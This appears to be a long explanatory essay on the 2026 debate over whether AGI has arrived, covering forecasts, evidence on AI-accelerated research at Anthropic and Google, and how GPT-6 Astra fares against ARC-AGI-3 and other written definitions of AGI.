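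The two companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to be precise. They tried relying on OpenAI's own judgement, a profit figure and a panel, then settled on fixed dates. This is strong evidence that they had no test of AGI they were both happy to rely on, but much weaker evidence that there was nothing to test for. A landlord and a tenant can replace "until winter" with "until 1 December" without doubting that winter exists. The new deal also let OpenAI sell all its products through other cloud providers, which it had reason to want whatever it thought about AGI.

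Under the clause, a declaration of AGI could have had very large implications for Microsoft in May 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that such a declaration would have none for businesses. But those effects would have come from a contract rather than from anything new the model could do, which fits their distinction between capability and power.

OpenAI's own leaders didn't agree about AGI either. Huxiu counts three answers from them within ten days around Astra's launch. Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had covered 80% of the distance. The third was Brockman's welcome to the AGI era.

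### Vague borders

The best reply to the argument from vagueness comes from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, who compares progress toward AGI to driving to a region with vague borders. A family driving from New York to the American Midwest agrees in New Jersey that they haven't arrived. Near the Ohio border they start to argue, because one of them counts Ohio, another thinks the Midwest starts at Indiana, and a third is waiting for cornfields. They disagree more because they are closer. Their argument doesn't show that the Midwest is unreal, and it will be over by the time they reach Iowa.

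On this view, the arguments over Astra are what one would expect near AGI. People can test the comparison later, because if AGI is a real region and AI keeps improving, the arguments should die down once systems are well inside it instead of continuing indefinitely as each side redefines AGI.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI in almost the same way but draws the opposite conclusion about the word. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was still far from the cloud, the word usefully pointed towards systems much broader than a spam filter. The best systems of 2026 are inside the cloud, where people take the word to mean different things. She adds that this might have mattered less if AI had improved evenly, because a system would then have met most definitions at about the same time. With uneven abilities, a system could meet some definitions long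 before others. Irving and Toner can both be right, since a term like "the Midwest" can refer to a real place and still be too vague to use as an address.

Irving's comparison counters one inference in Hanna and Bender's version of the argument, that AGI isn't real because the term is vague. The comparison can't prove by itself that AGI is real, because people can also argue over the borders of an imaginary country. Clear cases are better evidence. Almost everyone would agree that a spam filter isn't AGI and that a system that could learn and do any office job for years without help is. That leaves Hanna and Bender's warning about interests, which is more serious when the definition is vague, because people who get paid when AGI arrives will tend to conclude early that it has.

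Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument is almost unaffected, because it never relied on disagreement about the definition. They can accept that the region exists and still say that little changes at its edge. To refute them, somebody would have to find an abrupt change somewhere inside the region. Toner lists several candidates, including AI as adaptable as people and AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips. Her first is fully automated AI research, which is close to the development that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make them more likely to be wrong. They want early warning systems for it and note that it could come well before or well after AGI.

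## The case that AGI is still ahead and progress will continue

Todd's position is that AGI is a meaningful target, that no system has reached it and that AI will get much better. To answer critics who think AGI has arrived, people who hold this position need a definition that present systems don't meet. They also need to give critics who expect a plateau some reason to think the gains will continue. They mostly argue that forecasts of a plateau have a poor record and that AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI.

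### Who expects AGI, and when

Google DeepMind's leaders think AGI is still ahead and progress will continue. In September 2026 the company opened an institute to study what comes after AGI and said that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Two of the company's founders have also given dates for AGI's arrival.

In 2011, Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later repeated the forecast for Minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expected full AGI three to six years after that. On 25 November 2026 he became slightly more confident, putting the chance above 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

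Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years, though Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that other outlets give different earlier figures. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

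Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg, even though Legg's date is earlier. The Einstein Test resembles Legg's full AGI, which includes developing new scientific theories. If Minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's figures would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year after Hassabis's window ends. The test is also flawed in practice, because a system might fail for lack of training text. The world had produced far less by 1911 than a modern model trains on.

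OpenAI has a narrower target with a firmer date. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, forecast an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. The second system would handle entire research projects, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would set its own research questions, Fortune (2026) reported, although OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision.

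An automated AI researcher would not have to be AGI, since it could be very bad at most other jobs. But it might speed up the rest of AI development.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also gave a forecast of "two to three years" for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. All these forecasters work for companies that benefit when people believe AGI is near. Kanchwala rightly adds that their definitions differ and that agreeing on a number doesn't make it right.

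### Predictions of a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared that November, and GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam and help programmers with their work, followed in March 2023. As a forecast about capabilities, the title was very badly timed. But Marcus was largely complaining that bigger models would not become reliable or really understand what they wrote, and the complaint about reliability has held up much better, since models still hallucinate.

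The next wave came in November 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI's Orion had improved only modestly on GPT-4. The reporters had correctly described one method running into difficulty, but many readers thought the whole field was in trouble. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that within about six weeks OpenAI demonstrated o3, with benchmark results well beyond what people had anticipated. He adds that the actual release of o3 was slower and, against those expectations, underwhelming.

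GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected another leap like the one to GPT-4. Wildeford called it a small step for intelligence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, concluded that AGI before 2029 was now "substantially less likely". He thought progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, though without the very large jumps that bigger training runs might have brought, and he did not predict that it would stop. In the year that followed, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

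Even people who expected fast progress underestimated 2026. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra predicted the best model's time horizon on software tasks, at 50% success, by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave only a one in five chance of more than 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came out at roughly 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She now guessed more than 100 hours by December. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite contained few long tasks. But the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Ten more months of progress would probably make a 24-hour horizon easy to reach.

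In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. AI did so in July 2025. The median superforecaster also didn't expect even odds of AGI until 2081, a date that deserves less weight now that the group has so badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

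### Optimistic forecasts that failed

The optimists' record is older and no better:

- In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.
- In nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away.
- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years.
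- In early 2025 Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments that models might handle eight-hour software tasks, at 50% reliability, by that summer. Models reached that level about half a year late.

Amodei's record is harder to judge. In August 2023 he said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. As worded, that forecast probably came true, though critics who took it as a forecast of AGI count it as a failure. His January 2025 forecast used a far stricter standard and runs until January 2028. Critics who hear "two to three years" both times will think the date keeps slipping, but the definition has also become harder to meet.

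In August 2025 Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, said he still thought it would be possible to build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026, which is now less than a month away. Anthropic uses this term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Clark acknowledged that there were many reasons it might not happen.

Sceptics have mostly been wrong in their forecasts about specific tasks, such as winning an olympiad medal or solving a software problem of a given length, while optimists have mostly been wrong about when AI would take over a whole job. A plausible reason is that a forecast about a specific task needs a result people can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable results. A job also includes a lot of work that is hard to score, and other people have to trust the machine to do it.

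Forecasts that models will never manage some well-defined task therefore deserve little confidence, and so do forecasts that name the year when AI will replace a profession. The run of failed plateau forecasts shows that one disappointing model is poor evidence of a plateau. Each time, sceptics had seen one source of improvement weaken, and then another took over. These failures don't prove that the next plateau forecast will also fail, because a real plateau has to happen only once. Greenblatt was too optimistic about 2025 and then, it seems, too pessimistic about 2026, so even careful forecasts should have wide error bars.

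### How AI could offset diminishing returns

One argument for a plateau is that each gain takes much more effort than the last. This happened in chipmaking, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept adding researchers. AI companies can't multiply their human staff like that for long, but AI that does research could do the extra work, and each better model would do more of it.

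Suppose that each new generation of AI takes three times as much research effort as the one before.

- If each generation makes the research team one and a half times as productive, the next one takes twice as long, unless the company doubles its other resources.
- If it makes the team three times as productive, progress continues at the same pace without any extra resources.
- If it makes the team more than three times as productive, each generation arrives sooner than the last. This is runaway recursive self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion".

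Reaching AGI doesn't require runaway AI progress. Even in the first case, the company only has to double its other resources for each generation instead of tripling them.

By Amdahl's law, the work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even infinite speed on that 80% would give only a factor of 5, because people would still do the other 20% at the old pace. If AI could do 95% of the work 100 times faster, the factor would be almost 17. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, as AI takes over the last tasks. OpenAI likewise warns that the least automatable tasks will become the bottleneck, and that computing power may become one too.

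The law also explains why large increases in AI-written code imply much smaller gains in research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have at least doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. His estimate assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is worth as much. That is doubtful for AI-written code, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

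### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the feedback argument comes from METR, which sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Most of the assessors judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

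Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. It was about 1.7 before the data included Anthropic's latest unreleased models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

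An acceleration supports the feedback argument only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably influenced the initial jump in late 2025. That fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was then catching up with OpenAI on reinforcement learning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

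Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, instead credits the computing power used to run experiments. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labour alone raises the pace by only 46%, and doubling the pace without more chips takes about three and a half times the labour. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, and one could answer that AI deserves some credit for making them worth buying. But his way of dividing the credit would give the better forecast if chips ran short.

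Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks had been redacted. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

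Anthropic's public statements understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a large enough acceleration counts as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

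Faster progress on well-specified tasks may not mean faster progress towards AGI. METR calls the link between such tasks and wider ability uncertain. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and researchers at Anthropic described only "signs of life".

### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* covered this finding. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

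Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The article links his remark to faster releases, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

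The two statements can both be true. If each gain is harder than the last, AI could be doing a lot of useful research while the overall pace stays the same. That would be a modest form of the feedback argument, in which AI only offsets diminishing returns. But the trend would look just as steady if AI contributed little and Google's extra spending kept up the pace. The measured index is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, and it shows no acceleration.

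### Naam's case against a runaway

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. He thinks the world is well inside the first of the three cases above.

He mostly objects that impressive numbers don't translate fully into better models. Real research is harder than the benchmarks that stand in for it. Big increases in AI output bring sharply diminishing returns, as they seem to with code. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Google's steady index is what we would expect if he is right.

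Naam also wrote, on 27 September, that there were no signs of acceleration. METR published its assessment less than six weeks later, and that claim is now the weakest part of his case. But METR's result doesn't refute his main claim, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress for a while, particularly if the company is adding chips at the same time. Evidence that the loop sustains itself would be progress holding steady or accelerating after the supply of chips stopped growing, and no leading company has tried that.

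Others extrapolate from the same evidence to much faster progress. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Todd extends a trend in Anthropic's internal data and gets nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. By Amdahl's law, the last tasks left to automate would limit the overall speedup most, and they are probably the hardest for AI.

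Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology, so his argument doesn't support the case for a plateau. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### Where scepticism is warranted

The philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. What he calls the superintelligence perspective consists of three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who doubt the predicted speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the effects on society more gradual than proponents expect.

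Williams thinks responsible sceptics should not call today's systems stochastic parrots, deny abilities that AI plainly has, or confidently predict that deep learning will soon stop improving. He also thinks they should not assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. He concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so sceptics have to allow that it might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in societies' decisions.

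One of his general reasons for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a serious objection to a forecast of the fastest transformation in history, but a weaker one to the forecast that AI will keep improving and eventually match the breadth and level of human ability, which doesn't require an explosion or a particular year. People who followed the same rule in 2022 would have bet against an olympiad gold by 2025, as the superforecasters did.

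## How present systems fare against written definitions of AGI

Several written definitions of AGI are precise enough to check against present systems, at least in part. Of these, GPT-6 Astra does best on Chollet's, the definition language models once seemed furthest from meeting.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions or stated goal. On each turn it presses a key or selects a square and sees what changes. From this it has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic notions like objects, symmetry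 and gravity.

The score for each level compares the AI with people who completed it:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful player took, roughly the median, and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes 100 actions where the typical player took 10 scores 1%, and one that never finishes the level scores zero. Each level's score is capped just above the human level so that a lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. Because of the squaring, a middling score can be better than it looks. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

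In March 2026 no frontier model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that in another run with the second harness, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games, but this turned out to be wrong for the best models.

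### Which score measures the model

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the 37-point gap to the software around Astra. In the standard harness, however, the model can see its past moves and the notes it chose to write, but not the private reasoning behind them. A person in the same position would forget their train of thought after every move and have to rely on a notepad.

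OpenAI had objected to this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also pointed out that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

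The foundation had a good reason for using a plain harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the games, and one of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Scores from a harness like that mostly reflect how well its designers understood the games. The harness behind Astra's 99.9% score, however, contains no strategies for the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

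The 99.9% is therefore the better measure of the system people use. It was also obtained under conditions closer to those of the human players, who kept their memories between moves. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often can't separate a model from its tools. They admit that, awkwardly, a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent, as if people became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

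Astra's results at different settings suggest that it had lacked a way to keep track of what had already happened, and that once it had one, it didn't need more reasoning about each move. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extended reasoning turned off.

Even the lower score may be above the average person's. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on a private set that is harder for both people and AI.

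### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

The foundation warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize notes that the real world is far more complex and open-ended. Walsh similarly told Information Age that the test covers "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out much else. The foundation's definition refers to *any* skill a human can learn. These games are a tiny sample of those skills, and someone who masters them quickly may still be slow to learn others, such as calming an angry customer.

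The result also depends on measuring efficiency by the number of actions taken. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses, so people were still more than twenty times as efficient by cost.

Prior practice is harder to assess. The foundation believes that frontier models had effectively trained on its two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's correct code for colours, which nobody had given it. To prevent a repeat, the designers made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. If Astra had nevertheless practised on thousands of similar games, it would deserve less credit under Chollet's definition, which takes prior practice into account.

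Astra has therefore met Chollet's standard within these games, but nobody has tested it across the range of skills the definition covers. According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), Mike Knoop, another of the foundation's founders, considers invention the main remaining gap, and ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it.

### Emerging or competent

*Levels of AGI* places "emerging" AGI one level below "competent" AGI. An emerging AGI does a wide range of tasks about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, while a competent one matches at least the median *skilled* adult. In 2023 the DeepMind researchers who devised the scale rated ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as emerging. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces that part of their table. Todd reports that the DeepMind researchers kept the rating in a 2025 update.

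*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises "competent" as outperforming more than 50% of people, which omits the word "skilled" and sets a much lower bar. Most people have never drafted a contract, so an AI could draft one better than half the population and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. Astra may well be competent at most desk work under this looser definition. To judge it by the original definition, somebody would have to compare it with practitioners in a wide range of fields, and no published test does this.

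*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses "AGI" to mean roughly the competent level on the DeepMind scale, and it describes models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". After Astra's release, the consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that competent AGI had arrived. But Forrester used its own scale, on which a competent AGI works "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could fail in most fields and still qualify, so Forrester's verdict doesn't raise Astra's level on the DeepMind scale. Forrester had published its criteria a year before Astra, which neither Brockman nor Huang had done. It also noted that Astra did not retain what it learned in the ARC games after the run ended.

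### A typical person

Legg's "Minimal AGI" lowers the bar from a skilled adult to a typical person, but covers the whole usual range of human cognition. The nearest thing to a test for it is the procedure that Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, proposed in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning
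- two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition

Evaluators would give the AI a set of private tasks for each of the ten faculties, and give the same tasks and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then work out what share of the sample the AI outperforms in each faculty. An AI that fell well short of the median in any faculty would probably fail at some real task that most people can do.

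The researchers have published hypothetical example profiles, but none of a real system. Few good tests exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Huxiu reports that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests cover worst.

Minimal AGI is therefore untested, though Legg's forecast for its arrival implies that he doesn't think it is here yet. Lists of things AI can't do are a poor substitute for a test because they go out of date quickly. Todd wrote early in 2026 that models played Pokémon worse than children do, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Still, one ordinary task that AI remained unable to do would rule out Minimal AGI.

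### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed checklist. It is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests and divides human intelligence into broad abilities. The checklist covers ten of these, each worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Each ability's points are split among narrower skills. Visual processing, for example, has four points for perception, three for generating images and video, two for visual reasoning and one for scanning a complex scene.

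| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

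These scores are out of date, but nobody seems to have replaced them. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the old table in November. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 on every ability. Astra would presumably score higher than GPT-5.4.

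How much better a system scores depends on what the evaluator allows. An agent can save notes and look them up later, which might earn it several points for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions" because they use a strength to compensate for a weakness and create a brittle illusion of generality. For example, a model that rereads a huge record of past work uses its working memory to make up for not having learned anything, and they expect this to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would count any built-in tool as part of the system. The two groups could therefore give Astra quite different memory scores even if they agreed about everything it does.

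### How an average hides a disabling gap

On this scale, a system that remembers nothing new loses only ten points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an AI could score 90% and still be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

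Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the penalty into the total with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the combined score is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores matter more. Near p = 0, the combined score becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. Averaging the results for p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

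The 24% looks more exact than it is. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing the zeros with 1% would have given about 39%. He is right that a severe gap should lower the score by more than ten points, but the mathematics can't determine how much more. That depends on how often real tasks require the missing ability.

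One weak skill can keep an AI from doing a whole job, even if its average success rate is high. Suppose a job has ten necessary steps, and an AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 10% of the time at the tenth. Its average success rate across the steps is about 90%, but if the steps are independent, it completes the whole job only 0.99⁹ × 0.1, or about 9%, of the time. An employer would still need someone to do the tenth step.

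### Jaggedness

Gaps like this are common because AI ability is so uneven across tasks. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a broad test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and under 25% in education.

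Two models from rival companies were strong and weak in much the same fields, which suggests a common cause. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) argues that AI improves quickly where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. That fits the pattern, since many tasks close to programming have these advantages and most of a teacher's work lacks them. The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 gave a similar account in the spring, calling a model's reasoning "tied" to its knowledge of a field, whereas people can reason well about things they know little about. A few months later, Astra succeeded at games it had never seen, which weakens the strongest version of that view.

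*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a model's errors are local and hard to predict. A model may answer one question perfectly and then get a very similar one confidently wrong. Users who can't tell which answers to trust have to check all of them, which can use up much of the time the model saved. Two systems with the same average score can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

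### What "most economically valuable work" would require

OpenAI's charter says nothing about cognitive abilities, so a system could have a strange profile and still qualify.

To check whether a system meets the charter's definition, someone would first have to list all economically valuable work and decide whether to weight it by hours, wages or number of occupations. The system would then have to do more than half of that weighted total better than the people who now do it. It would also have to work without a person to specify each task, catch errors and finish the difficult parts.

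The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, and the answer makes a big difference. Suppose physical work made up 40% of the total and AI could do none of it. If physical work counted, AI would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of everything else. If the definition covered only work done on a computer, AI would have to outperform people at slightly more than half of that work.

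Benchmarks can't settle whether present systems meet a definition of AGI. Besides the AutomationBench result, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. But a success rate doesn't show whether the AI did better than the person who would otherwise have done the task, or how much work was left for someone else. Epoch AI argues that researchers mostly track what is easy to measure. It suggests choosing tasks that people do at work and regularly checking how well AI does them, even though the grading would be less rigorous.

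The day after Astra's launch, Bauschard called it "proto-AGI" and wrote that the public evidence did not show that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Public benchmarks have not shown this since, and only evidence from real jobs could show it.

### Older tests and a bet

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposals, some of them decades old. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers had proposed. For two of the oldest ideas, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. A program passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers cannot explain. Other proposals require a body. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar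 kitchen, which a language model can't attempt without a robot to control.

The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Evidence that a system is general has to come from that system. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra formalised and verified it.

One of the more recent proposals on the society's list is a bet from December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will donate $20,000 to charity if AI falls short by the end of 2027, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if it doesn't. The tasks are:

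1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invention.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
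7. Write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write screenplays that deserve an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

A system must complete tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human help. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, using around a million dollars of computing power and ten person-weeks of work, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide, and there is no official tally yet.

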